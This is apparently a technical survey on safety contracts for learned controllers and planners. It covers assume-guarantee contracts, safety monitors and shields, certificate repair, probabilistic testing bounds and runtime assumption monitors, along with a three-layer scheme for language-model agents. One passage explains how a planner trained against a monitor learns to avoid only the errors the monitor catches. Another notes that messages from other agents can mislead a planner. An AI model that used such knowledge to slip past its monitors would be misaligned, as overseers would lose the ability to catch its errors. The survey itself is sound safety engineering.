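The planner's ability to find a plan also depends on bounded prediction error, but only over intervals that have already ended, so the proof can use induction over the intervals. Each guarantee bounds the distance to the goal at a particular step, which induction can prove, whereas it could not prove a guarantee that the state eventually arrives with no step specified. Because the bounds shrink, the state does arrive. The proof covers only the planning steps, but the paper's definition of progress requires the state to stay near the goal at all later times. A bound on how far the state can move within one interval would close this gap.

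The case study is a simulated energy store with a battery, a supercapacitor for fast changes, and voltage limits of 380 and 420 volts. The planner acts every 0.5 seconds, which is longer than the calculated settling time of 0.43 seconds. *V* reached at most 5.73, while Γ never fell below 12.1. The battery reached its target charge after about 3.8 seconds, or eight planning steps.

If the optimizer finds no plan, the system keeps the previous target and stays safe, but it makes no progress until the optimizer succeeds again. Takayama and colleagues also assume that every target lies well inside the limits and that Γ − *V* stays above a fixed positive value while the governor's target is moving. These assumptions exclude the parked-car problem. Without them, a planner could keep setting targets beyond a limit indefinitely, and the governor would safely stop short of each one.

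A learned planner could use the safety half of the framework unchanged, because that half holds for any target, and a limiter could enforce *r̄*. The progress half is harder to carry over, because a network has no cost *J* that provably falls at every step. Someone would have to find such a measure of progress and show that the network's choices reduce it, which again raises the problem of the missing specification.

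### From tracking error to the planner's margin

If the planner is given the maximum distance the vehicle can stray from a plan, it can leave enough room from the start. For example, if the vehicle can stray up to 20 centimetres sideways, a planned clearance of 1.2 metres from the parked car guarantees the required 1 metre, so the monitor does not need to reject the path.

Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems*, calculate such a margin for a simulated robot in a maze. The planner uses a simple model in which it chooses the acceleration directly. The real robot can change its acceleration only gradually, so it deviates from the plan in turns. The tracking controller reduces a measure of the deviation whenever it exceeds γ times the planned acceleration, where γ is a constant of the controller. If the robot starts on the planned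 path, the tracking error therefore never exceeds

ε = γ × (largest acceleration the planner may request).

The planner must keep a distance of ε from every wall. The narrowest corridor is 0.75 units wide. If the controller updates at least twice a second, ε is at most 0.23, which leaves a strip of at least 0.75 − 2 × 0.23 = 0.29 units for the planned path. At one update a second, ε is 0.83, so no strip remains and no safe plan exists.

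In this design, faster updates also reduce the acceleration that the planner may request, so Stamouli and colleagues chose two updates a second, the slowest rate that left enough room. Their result holds for any planner that respects the tightened limits, including a learned one if a monitor enforces them. However, it guarantees the robot's distance from the walls only at the planning steps, which occur once a second. Ruling out that the robot cuts a corner between steps would require a bound on its path between samples, like the one in the contracts of Mazo and colleagues.

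A single error margin has to cover the least accurate driving. *Safe Hierarchical Model Predictive Control and Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Kögel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each operating mode its own contract, and the planner enlarges every obstacle by the maximum error of the chosen mode. For example, the error might be at most 0.1 units in a slow mode and 0.4 in a fast mode. A corridor 0.75 units wide then has a usable strip of 0.55 units in the slow mode and none in the fast mode, so the planner can slow down for the corridor and speed up afterwards. The planner also checks the controller's time steps between planning steps.

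Kögel and colleagues prove that if a plan exists now and the controller keeps its contract, a plan also exists at the next planning step. Under these conditions, the planner always has an acceptable plan to propose. The system may still never reach its destination, because standing still at a safe place can also count as a plan.

Errors can accumulate when a planner looks many steps ahead. In the energy store, the predicted battery charge is off by about 0.06 ampere-seconds per step, so the margin grows to 1.2 by the end of the 20-step horizon, which still leaves room around the target of 5. The error for the supercapacitor is about 1.75 per step, which would add up to more than 30. Enforcing the supercapacitor's charge limits with that margin would make planning impossible, so Takayama and colleagues let the planner violate those limits and accept a weaker guarantee.

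### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

Margins help with known limits, but when a new obstacle appears and stays, a monitor may have to correct the same controller in the same place on every trip. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this repeated correction with a single repair.

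They start with a controller that has a barrier certificate, a function *B* of the state that is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe one. From any safe state *x*, the next state *x*′ must satisfy *B*(*x*′) ≤ λ*B*(*x*), with λ between 0 and 1. If *B* is at most zero now, it stays at most zero, so the system never becomes unsafe. A new obstacle breaks the proof, because *B* may be zero or negative inside it.

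The method draws a box around the obstacle and looks for a new certificate that applies only there. It first tries changing only the last layer of the certificate network, which is a linear programming problem. If this fails, it also adjusts the controller inside the box, and as a last resort it retrains both there. Conditions at the border of the box ensure that the old and new certificates are compatible. When all checks succeed, the theorem guarantees that the system avoids the old and new unsafe regions forever, assuming the model of its dynamics is right.

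The comparison with shielding used 200 runs per setting. The table gives the results for B1 and B2, two of the four benchmarks. Run time includes the repair for the repair method, and all safety checks and interventions for shielding.

| Benchmark and new obstacles | Interventions by the shield | Run time in seconds, repair / shield | Average reward, repair / shield | Success, repair / shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
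| B1, one | 622 | 67.9 / 269.8 | 57.10 / 56.14 | 100% / 100% |
| B1, two | 972 | 81.4 / 413.6 | 55.37 / 53.96 | 100% / 100% |
| B1, three | 1,354 | 95.7 / 573.2 | 54.59 / 51.30 | 100% / 97% |
| B2, one | 241 | 50.1 / 102.0 | 95.11 / 94.83 | 100% / 100% |
| B2, two | 270 | 104.5 / 116.2 | 94.89 / 94.12 | 100% / 100% |
| B2, three | 389 | 115.4 / 158.6 | 94.70 / 93.05 | 100% / 99% |

Whether shielding or repair takes less total time depends on the number of runs. With one obstacle in B1, the shield adds about 1.35 seconds to each run, so repair saves time overall after about 50 runs. Across the six settings, this threshold ranges from about 33 to 180 runs. A repair might therefore be justified for a building site but would not be for a car parked for ten minutes. Lv and colleagues likewise recommend shielding for short-lived changes.

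In the four settings where both methods always succeeded, the shield's reward was still 0.3 to 1.4 points lower. Interventions therefore seem to reduce performance somewhat without causing failures, though part of the difference may come from the adjustments to the repaired controller. With three obstacles in B1, six of the 200 shielded runs failed, which is unlikely to be chance. The two failures in B2 could be chance. The success rate does not separate collisions from runs that stopped short of the goal, so we can't tell from it whether the shield failed at safety or at progress.

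Repair also lowered the average reward, which was 16.2% below that of the original controller after five new obstacles. The certificate covers only safety, so this measured reward is the evidence for progress.

### Repairing the controller itself

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) starts from a learned controller that has failed verification. Blocking only the last action before a crash is often too late, so the paper's method, ReachECO, looks for the earlier decisions that need to change.

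The algorithm applies to controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and choose one action for each. It calculates, step by step, which states the system can reach. When it finds a possible crash, it searches for other actions from that point. If none is safe, it goes back one step and searches for a safe sequence of actions that is one step longer. Different crashes may call for different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for a single assignment of actions to cells that prevents all the crashes and stays close to the original controller.

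The algorithm always stops, either with a repaired controller or with the answer "unknown". A repaired controller is safe from every starting state considered. This guarantee holds for a fixed number of steps, or forever if the set of reachable states has stopped growing. If the search tries every action and the solver does not run out of time, the algorithm finds a repair whenever one exists within its approximation of the dynamics.

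In a cruise-control task where the car follows a vehicle moving at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so safety and performance did not conflict in this task. In a smaller version of the task, repair took 163 seconds on average when the algorithm did not collect the states from which a crash is unavoidable, and 3 seconds when it knew them all in advance. A team that has already computed the recoverable states for a monitor could reuse them to speed up repair.

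In another task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behavior in 1,000 sampled runs but still failed verification. A repair that changed 39 cells made it certifiable and took 42 seconds. The sampled runs almost never visited several of these cells, so the repair may have removed rare dangers or only satisfied a conservative approximation.

A patch that changes the controller only in certain cells preserves most of the earlier test results. Only runs that enter a changed cell can end differently, so if these make up a share *q* of all runs, the success rate falls by at most *q*, just as with interventions. Retraining the whole network gives no such bound. As before, the certificate covers only safety.

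Both repair methods have so far dealt with small systems, such as a pendulum or a docking spacecraft. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional dynamics as the main remaining challenge. A planner that reads camera images has far too many possible inputs for this kind of search, so a rule against repeating rejected manoeuvres is the more practical remedy for now.

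## Contracts that hold with a probability

A neural network that processes camera images is too large for most proofs, but engineers can run it thousands of times and count the failures. Those counts can support claims such as "the car keeps its distance in at least 95% of runs". To combine such claims, engineers need contracts that hold with a probability.

### Two probabilities for one contract

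Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, divide a component's inputs into two groups. Some, such as sensor noise, follow a known probability distribution, and others, such as another driver's actions, may take any value. A component satisfies a contract at level β if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take values for which every run that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee, whatever the other inputs are. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) also extends contracts to random systems, using a temporal logic for random signals.

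*ScenicProver* uses a simpler definition. It draws whole runs from a distribution and takes the probability that "the assumption implies the guarantee" is true of a run. The implication is false only when the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, so

P(*A* ⇒ *G*) = 1 − P(*A*) × (1 − P(*G* | *A*)).

P(*G* | *A*) is the probability of the guarantee among the runs in which the assumption holds, and it can be much lower than P(*A* ⇒ *G*). Suppose a planner's contract assumes that a pedestrian steps onto the road and guarantees that the car stops in time. Pedestrians step out on 1% of trips, and the car stops in time on half of those. The contract fails on 0.5% of trips, so P(*A* ⇒ *G*) is 99.5%, while P(*G* | *A*) is 50%. If the car never stopped in time, P(*A* ⇒ *G*) would still be 99%.

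Trips without a pedestrian satisfy the contract automatically because the assumption *A* does not hold on them. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) builds this convention into its definition of a contract. The probability that a trip satisfies the contract equals the probability that the guarantee holds given *A* only if *A* always holds or the guarantee never fails when *A* holds. Anyone who publishes the first probability should therefore also publish P(*A*), so that readers can calculate the second.

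### Combining several probabilities

Suppose a car's trip requires three stages to succeed, with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Their failure rates add up to 6%, so all three succeed with probability at least 0.94. This bound doesn't require independence, because overlapping failures can only reduce the number of failed trips. If the failures are independent, the probability is the product, about 0.941. Assuming independence makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference when there are many steps.

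| How the failures relate | Three stages | 10,000 decisions that each fail with probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0.94 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.941 | 0.368 |
| They coincide as much as possible | 0.97 | 0.9999 |

A car that decides ten times a second makes 10,000 decisions in about 17 minutes. The bound without independence is then 1 − 10,000 × 0.0001 = 0, which is useless because it holds for any car. Guaranteeing 0.99 this way would require each decision's failure probability to be at most one in a million.

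Conditional probabilities give a better bound without requiring independence. If each decision fails with probability at most 0.0001 *given that all earlier ones succeeded*, a drive of 10,000 decisions succeeds with probability at least 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.368. Engineers can also test whole drives instead of single decisions, counting each drive as one success or one failure regardless of how many decisions it contains.

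Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts at levels β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub>, the pair satisfies the composed contract at level β<sub>1</sub>β<sub>2</sub>. The two contracts must have separate, independent random inputs, which excludes a planner and a monitor that read the same noisy camera. Also, neither component may control an input that the other contract treats as random, which excludes a monitor contract that treats the planner's proposals as random. Delahaye and Caillaud handle this second problem by adding a small component that may pass on either the random value or the real one, so the proof has to cover both. It is simpler to let the monitor's contract allow any proposal, as the Simplex proof does.

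### How many tests a probability needs

If a system fails each run with probability *r*, then *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *r* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is just under 5%. An engineer who observes 3,000 independent runs without a failure can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.001. If one run fails, the engineer needs about 4,700 runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

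The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the target failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 failure-free runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. In a drone case study for *ScenicProver*, eight hours of simulation produced 1,752 runs, or about one every 16 seconds. At that speed, the 3,000 runs needed for a target of 0.001 would take about 14 hours, and three million would take about a year and a half on the same equipment. All of the runs have to be repeated after retraining.

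A contract takes more trips to test when its assumption rarely holds. Testing whether the car stops for pedestrians takes 3,000 runs *with* a pedestrian. If 1% of ordinary trips include one, that means 300,000 trips, unless a simulator can generate such scenes directly. Testers should also fix the number of runs in advance, as *ScenicProver* does, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will overstate it.

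### Tests, proofs and assumptions in one argument

*ScenicProver* builds on Scenic, a programming language for describing random environments such as traffic scenes. Engineers define an interface for each component, which lists its inputs from other components, its outputs, its sensor readings and its actions on the world. Inside the interface there may be a few lines of readable code or a black box such as a neural network, which the tool only needs to run. Each piece of evidence for a contract gives a lower bound *p* on its probability and a confidence *c* in that bound. There are three kinds:

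- **Tests.** The tool draws scenes, simulates them, counts the runs that satisfy the contract and calculates *p* with a standard statistical formula.
- **Proofs.** The user writes a proof in Lean 4, a language whose software checks mathematical proofs. A valid proof gives *p* = 1. This works only for simple code without loops.
- **Assumptions.** The user enters *p* and *c* directly, for example from a manufacturer's data.

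If two contracts have probability bounds *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, established with confidence *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, their combination has bound *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1 with confidence *c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>. This requires the evidence for the two bounds to be independent, but not the components' failures. In practice, the requirement hardly matters. Two results at 99.9% confidence give 99.8% together, and without independent evidence the combined confidence would be only 0.0001 percentage points lower.

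The main case study is an emergency-braking system that must stay more than five metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The study assumes that the manufacturers guarantee the radar for cars at least 1.8 metres wide and the laser when there is no rain or snow. If both of these sensors' readings are within ten centimetres of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the camera's reading is. The camera, which stands for a learned component, therefore needs no contract under these conditions. A Lean proof shows that the monitor brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short.

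The sensor guarantees cover about 35% of the scenes. The tool can recognize these scenes from the weather and the other car's width, so it counts them as successes and uses all its simulation time on the other 65%. The table compares this method with testing the perception system under all conditions, where each method gets eight hours of simulation.

| | Tests under all conditions | Proof for 35%, tests for the rest |
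|---|---|---|
| Valid runs, including those the proof covers | 3,594 | 5,519 |
| Runs with an inaccurate distance | 220 | 197 |
| Perception accurate (99.9% confidence) | at least 92.55% | at least 95.59% |
| Brakes work as specified (assumed) | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Car keeps its distance (99.8% confidence) | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |

With the proof, 15 minutes of simulation gave a stronger result than eight hours without it. However, the failure counts from the two series of tests are hard to reconcile. If the sensor guarantees hold in the simulator, only the other 65% of scenes can produce failures, so the right-hand column implies a failure rate of about 3.6% over all scenes. The tests under all conditions found 6.1%, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Either the simulated radar and laser sometimes broke the guarantees that the proof relies on,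 or the two series differed in some other way. If the sensors did break the guarantees, the 94.59% would apply only to a car with better sensors than the simulated one.

The drone study shows a similar but smaller gain. The drone has to stay at least one metre from a wall and the floor and meet progress conditions. Testing alone supported a probability of 99.61%, and adding proofs raised this to 99.81%, both at 99.9% confidence. The team took a long time to write the braking proofs by hand, but the AI program Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so a faulty one would not pass, but people still have to make sure the contracts state the right conditions.

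Both results apply to simulated systems, and *ScenicProver* leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The braking study also models the camera as a formula that adds random noise to the true distance, rather than as a neural network. The study shows how to combine different kinds of evidence, but its bound allows failure on one run in twenty, which is too weak a guarantee to justify putting a car on the road.

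### An argument for three layers

Agents built on language models can also fail by producing a plan that is physically safe but that nobody authorized. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that such agents need three separately certified layers. Their example is a care robot that has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

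| Layer | Question | When it can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Does the plan match the request, the rules and ethical limits? | Before observing the surroundings | Reject a route through a bathroom with the camera on |
| Operational | Is the robot certified to act in the present surroundings? | After sensing, before moving | Skip room 15 during a medical procedure |
| Functional | Is the motion itself safe? | While moving | Stop when a resident enters the corridor |

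Each layer's guarantee discharges the next layer's assumption. The argument has three premises:

1. The plan's authorization must be settled before execution, using only information available before the robot observes the world, because physical actions are often irreversible.
2. Whether the surroundings are suitable depends on their actual state, which the robot can learn only by sensing.
3. Whether the motion is safe depends on the path the robot actually takes, which does not exist until it moves.

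Bensalem and colleagues consider each way of merging two layers. A check made before sensing must rely on a guess about the state of the world. A combined check during motion gives the motion controller no fixed verdict on the surroundings to rely on. A component that checks both authorization and motion must do so at different times, so it still contains two stages. They conclude that any design with fewer than three certified stages either violates a premise or "implicitly" rebuilds the three stages inside one component.

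They calculate the probability that all layers succeed with the chain rule,

P(safe) = *p*<sub>U</sub> × *p*<sub>O|U</sub> × *p*<sub>F|OU</sub>.

The second factor is the operational layer's success rate on plans that were correctly approved, and the third is the functional layer's success rate when both earlier layers have succeeded. The formula is exact even if the layers' successes are not independent. It also includes the benefit of filtering, since a good user layer may remove plans that would have caused problems in later layers.

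The paper illustrates the calculation with a success rate of 0.95 for the first layer and conditional success rates of 0.94 and 0.96 for the next two, which multiply to a joint success rate of 0.857. It gives the layers' separate success rates as 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which guarantee a joint rate of at least 0.77 without assuming independence. The paper also assumes that each pair of layers fails together on 2% of runs and all three on 0.4%, which makes the joint rate exactly 0.826. This contradicts the first result, since both calculations are supposed to be exact. To match the other rates, the conditional rates would have to be about 0.916 and 0.949.

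Another formula in the paper, which adds the three pairwise rates of 2% to 0.77, does not give a valid lower bound. Its result of 0.83 is higher than the exact value of 0.826 because it counts runs in which all three layers fail one time too many. Each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs, so all three fail together in at most 2%, and a valid lower bound is 0.77 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.81. The errors do not affect the argument for three layers, but they show how easily conditional estimates can make a system look safer than the evidence supports.

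### Whether the number three follows

The number of layers depends largely on the premises. The first premise requires a decision before any observation, the second a decision after observation, and the third a decision during motion, so accepting all three already means accepting three stages.

The first premise is also stricter than its justification requires. Irreversible actions are a reason to authorize a plan before the robot acts, but the robot could still read its sensors first, check the plan and the surroundings together, and only then start moving. This two-stage design would never carry out an unauthorized action. It might also apply the rules better, because whether the robot may enter a room can depend on whether the resident is asleep. If authorization is required only before the robot acts, one check before motion and another during motion are enough.

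Bensalem and colleagues anticipate a component that performs two checks in sequence and count it as an implicit version of their layers. This makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since any successful design with fewer components would count as a three-layer design. The same reasoning could also justify more layers, because a robot receives new information in every control cycle and one could draw a boundary at each cycle.

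The chain rule does not determine the number of factors either. For a two-stage design, it has two factors, and engineers can estimate both. Bensalem and colleagues prove that such a design does not provide the three factors in their formula, but the design does not need them.

Their weaker point, that checks should be divided by the information they need, is convincing. No check can certify something that depends on information it does not have, so a filter that reads only the text of a plan cannot rule out a collision with furniture that someone moves later. Visible boundaries between checks also let auditors measure each one separately. But these reasons do not establish that there must be three checks.

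Even with the right layers, the probabilities are hard to estimate. Bensalem and colleagues name these open problems:

- **Dependent data.** Each step of an agent depends on the previous ones, so statistical methods for independent samples do not apply. The uncertainties also add up across layers, and every new language model needs new estimates.
- **Drift.** They propose contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually, instead of lapsing at once, as conditions drift away from the assumptions. This needs a measure of distance between behaviors, which exists for speeds and times but not for the meaning of a plan.
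- **Several agents.** The user layer checks a plan against a request from a person. It does not check messages from other agents, which might mislead the planner without containing any forbidden instruction.

The paper also acknowledges that a layer could satisfy its safety contract by blocking every action, and that the framework has no theory of the trade-off between safety and task performance.

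### When planner and monitor fail together

In the three-layer calculation, every layer has to succeed, so it is better if failures coincide. For a monitor that backs up a planner, the opposite is true, because an accident happens only if both fail:

P(accident) = P(planner error) × P(monitor misses it | planner error).

Multiplying the planner's error rate by the monitor's miss rate can greatly underestimate the accident rate when both fail for the same reason. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous proposal on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor missed one dangerous proposal in 1,000 in its own tests. The product is one accident in a million trips. If low sun causes half of the planner's errors, and the monitor uses the same camera and also fails to detect the obstacle, an accident happens on at least one trip in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

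The monitor's miss rate has to be measured on errors that the planner actually makes. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them, the monitor would have to catch 3,000 in a row. If the planner makes one error per 1,000 trips, collecting that many would take three million trips. Artificial errors are much faster to collect, but they may be easier to catch than real ones.

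Training the planner can make an old estimate of the monitor's miss rate too low. If developers penalize the planner when the monitor intervenes, the planner learns to avoid the errors that the monitor catches but not those it misses. The planner then makes fewer errors, but the monitor misses a larger share of them. Multiplying the new error rate by the old miss rate would therefore predict too few accidents.

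Separate sensors reduce this dependence. For language-model agents, Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a physical model that shares no parameters with the language model. They also suggest using different language models in different layers, but note that these models share much of their training data and all process the same plan. Even a monitor whose proof covers every proposal can fail together with the planner if its assumptions about sensing and braking do not hold in the same situations where the planner makes mistakes.

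### When the tests do not match the road

A probability estimated from tests applies only to the mix of situations tested. The table shows a planner that moves to a region with more snow but keeps the same failure rate in each kind of weather.

| Weather | Failure rate | Share of test trips | Share of trips in the new region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.1% | 90% | 50% |
| Rain | 1% | 9% | 20% |
| Snow | 10% | 1% | 30% |
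| **All trips** | | **0.28% fail** | **3.25% fail** |

The overall failure rate rises almost twelvefold without any change to the car. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this by keeping a separate guarantee for each situation, with a measure of its uncertainty. It combines these guarantees into an overall figure, weighted by how likely each situation is in operation. If the mix of situations changes, engineers can recalculate the overall figure without repeating the tests.

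The emergency-braking result needs the same correction. In a rainy region, the conditions for both sensor guarantees might hold in 10% of scenes instead of 35%. If the tested bound of 93.34% for the remaining scenes still applied, the result for the whole car would fall from 94.59% to about 93%.

Changing a component such as the planner also changes the mixture of situations the car gets into. *ScenicProver* presents retesting only the changed components as an advantage of contracts. This works for proofs that cover every run, but the paper's rule for combining probabilities requires both results to apply to the same distribution of runs. If a new planner follows other cars more closely, the perception system has to measure different distances, and the old tests may no longer represent them. After retraining the planner, engineers can reuse the monitor's proof but may have to repeat statistical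 tests even of unchanged components.

Recalculating the weights works only for situations that the tests covered, and only if the failure rate within each situation stays the same. Heavy snow at night may be much more dangerous than the light snow in the tests, even though both fall into the same row of the table. The table has no estimate for fog, so the car would have to recognize while driving that it has left the tested conditions.

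## Checking assumptions while the system runs

A car needs some way to detect when it has entered conditions its developers never tested, such as fog. The monitor that checks the planner's proposals can't do this because it assumes the expected conditions hold. On an icy road, it still uses the dry-road braking figure and lets through proposals that don't leave enough room to stop. A safety proof that depends on an assumption therefore needs a separate monitor to check that assumption.

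Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add this assumption monitor to the contract as a second promise:

(*A* ⇒ *G*) and (¬*A* ⇒ *Alarm*).

If the assumption holds, the component keeps its guarantee, and if the assumption fails, an alarm goes off.

### What follows from a broken assumption

Suppose the proof assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s², and rain reduces this to 2.5 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car now needs 20 metres to stop instead of 10. The guarantee no longer holds, but the car may still avoid a collision. If a stationary lorry is 60 metres ahead and the planner slows down early, the drive ends safely. The car hits the lorry only if the planner lets it get closer than its actual stopping distance, for instance by approaching to within 12 metres at 10 m/s. The monitor still permits this because it assumes the car can stop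 in 10 metres.

The difference between a failed assumption and a failed guarantee matters after an accident. If the guarantee failed while the assumption held, the component broke its contract, but if the assumption had already failed, the contract does not show whether the component was at fault. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents a run-time checker that reports assumption failures separately from guarantee violations. The checker treats the contract as active until one or the other is certain.

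### What software can observe

A monitor can check an assumption about the world only through the data it receives. Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS positions. Its contract assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, that the values lie in the usual ranges, and that the times never decrease. The monitor checks the numbers after standard input functions have read them, so it doesn't receive the line breaks and can't check that each line contains all three values.

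The comparison is between two versions of the program. One reads the numbers one at a time, and the other reads a whole line and takes the first three numbers from it. Both are correct if the assumption holds.

| Change in the input | Reads number by number | Reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| A new sensor adds an altitude to each line | Wrong values, alarm likely | Correct result, no alarm |
| The line breaks disappear | Correct result, no alarm | Wrong result, no alarm |

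In the first row, the number-by-number version reads the altitude as the next time and the next time as a latitude. That time is 1,000, which is not a possible latitude, so the alarm goes off. In the bottom right cell, the whole journey arrives as one long line. The program reads one position and ignores the rest, so it calculates a distance of zero. That position is valid, so the monitor raises no alarm.

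Sokolsky and colleagues can verify before deployment that their monitor never raises an alarm on input that meets the assumption, but this does not guarantee that it detects every violation. Comparing the assumption's state machine with the monitor's would list the undetected deviations, but working out which are harmful seems harder. In this example, a final line with the number of positions would reveal the error.

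Some violations cannot be detected from the data. Suppose the car's only distance sensor always reads 0.7 metres too long. For a lorry 20 metres away, it reads 20.7 metres, which is what an accurate sensor would read for a lorry 20.7 metres away. The readings stay identical as the car approaches, but only the accurate sensor satisfies the half-metre assumption. A monitor that uses only these readings cannot distinguish the two cases, so the car needs another source of information. Tyre grip is a little easier to check, because the difference between a dry and an icy road shows as soon as the car brakes, though that may be too late.

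Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that engineers cannot directly monitor every property they have verified. With a learned planner, the assumption may be missing, because nobody knows exactly under which conditions the network drives well. When engineers can derive the condition, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft, the monitor only has to compare the network's outputs with it. In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, Torfah proposes learning the condition instead. His framework treats the system as a black box and trains a monitor to predict from recent observations whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which the learned component is safe to use. It refines the monitor with counterexamples. This supplies the missing assumption, but engineers then have to show that the learned monitor is correct.

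### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A monitor often can't determine whether an assumption holds, but it can estimate how likely the assumption is to hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-step method for combining such estimates.

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula over them that is sufficient for safety, such as *A*<sub>1</sub> ∧ *A*<sub>2</sub> (both must hold).
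2. Build one monitor for each assumption and calibrate it. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the moments when it outputs 0.8, the assumption holds in 80%.
3. Combine the outputs with a rule that suits the formula.

Suppose the car's safety depends on accurate distance readings (*A*<sub>1</sub>) and enough grip (*A*<sub>2</sub>), and the monitors output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 that these assumptions hold. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they are not independent, the probability can lie anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8. Averaging the outputs would give 0.85, which is impossible because the assumptions cannot both hold more often than the less likely one does.

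Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative simplification unless the violations share a cause. But when a formula needs both assumptions, a shared cause makes the independence estimate too low, and therefore conservative. If rain both blurs the sensor and reduces grip, the failures overlap, and the probability that both assumptions hold is above 0.72. The warning about shared causes does apply when one of two assumptions is enough, as with redundant sensors. If each sensor works with probability 0.9, at least one works with probability 0.99 if they are independent, but only 0.9 if they always fail together. A shared cause can also make both monitors wrong at once, for instance if the calibration data contained no fog.

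The verified system is safe whenever its assumptions hold, so the chance that it is safe is at least the chance that they hold. If a monitor never overestimates the chance that the assumptions hold, its estimate therefore never overestimates the chance of safety. The estimate may be far too low, though, if the system usually stays safe when an assumption fails. To bound that error as well, the researchers require that failed assumptions usually lead to unsafe behaviour.

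Tests of the method used two simulated systems with neural network controllers. An underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One assumption for each system was that it was in a state for which the proof had succeeded, and the other was that its motion and measurements matched the model. To violate the second assumption, the researchers made the hill steeper in some of the 2,002 car runs. In the 194 underwater vehicle runs, a fin got stuck with a probability of one third.

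The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the stated confidence and how often the system was safe. The ranking score is the probability that a safe case gets higher confidence than an unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Car: error | Car: ranking | Underwater vehicle: error | Underwater vehicle: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
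| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

The product is clearly better than either monitor alone for the car, but only slightly better than the first monitor for the underwater vehicle. Unlike the last two methods, the product does not need data in which both monitors ran at the same time, so separate teams can develop and calibrate their monitors.

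When the assumptions failed, the car still succeeded in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in only 6%, so these assumptions were close to the real limits of safety. A proof with a wide margin would produce many more harmless violations.

### Contracts in a simulated driving system

Developers can also monitor contracts during tests to find out which component failed. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta did this in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) for InterFuser, a learned driving agent, in the CARLA simulator. InterFuser drove on a three-lane highway with two other cars. The researchers first used a model checker to prove that the component contracts together rule out a crash, then checked the same contracts on 288 simulated drives.

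They formalized safe states with two conditions on the car's speed *v* and its distance *d* to the nearest car ahead in its lane:

- The state is safe if *d* > *v*²/(2 × 4.6), so that braking at 4.6 m/s² stops the car in time.
- The state is dangerous if *d* ≤ *v*²/(2 × 4.6) + 1, which adds a margin of one metre.

At 10 m/s, the braking distance is 10.9 metres. At 11.5 metres, the state is both dangerous and safe, which means the car has to brake now and can still stop.

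The planner's contract relies on the distance the car can drive without a collision, which InterFuser already calculates. Whenever the estimated positions of the other cars make the state dangerous, this distance must be short enough to indicate danger too. The contract doesn't require a definition of good driving, because it applies only to these dangerous states and doesn't otherwise constrain the plan.

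| Component | Guarantee | Drives with a violation (of 288) | Crashes with a violation just before (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole car | Brakes if the true state is dangerous | 151 | 57 |
| Perception | Position errors stay within bounds | 169 | 58 |
| Control | Brakes if the estimated state is dangerous | 127 | 52 |
| Planner, part of control | Indicates danger if the estimated state is dangerous | 123 | 50 |
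| Decision, part of control | Brakes if the planner indicates danger | 105 | 45 |

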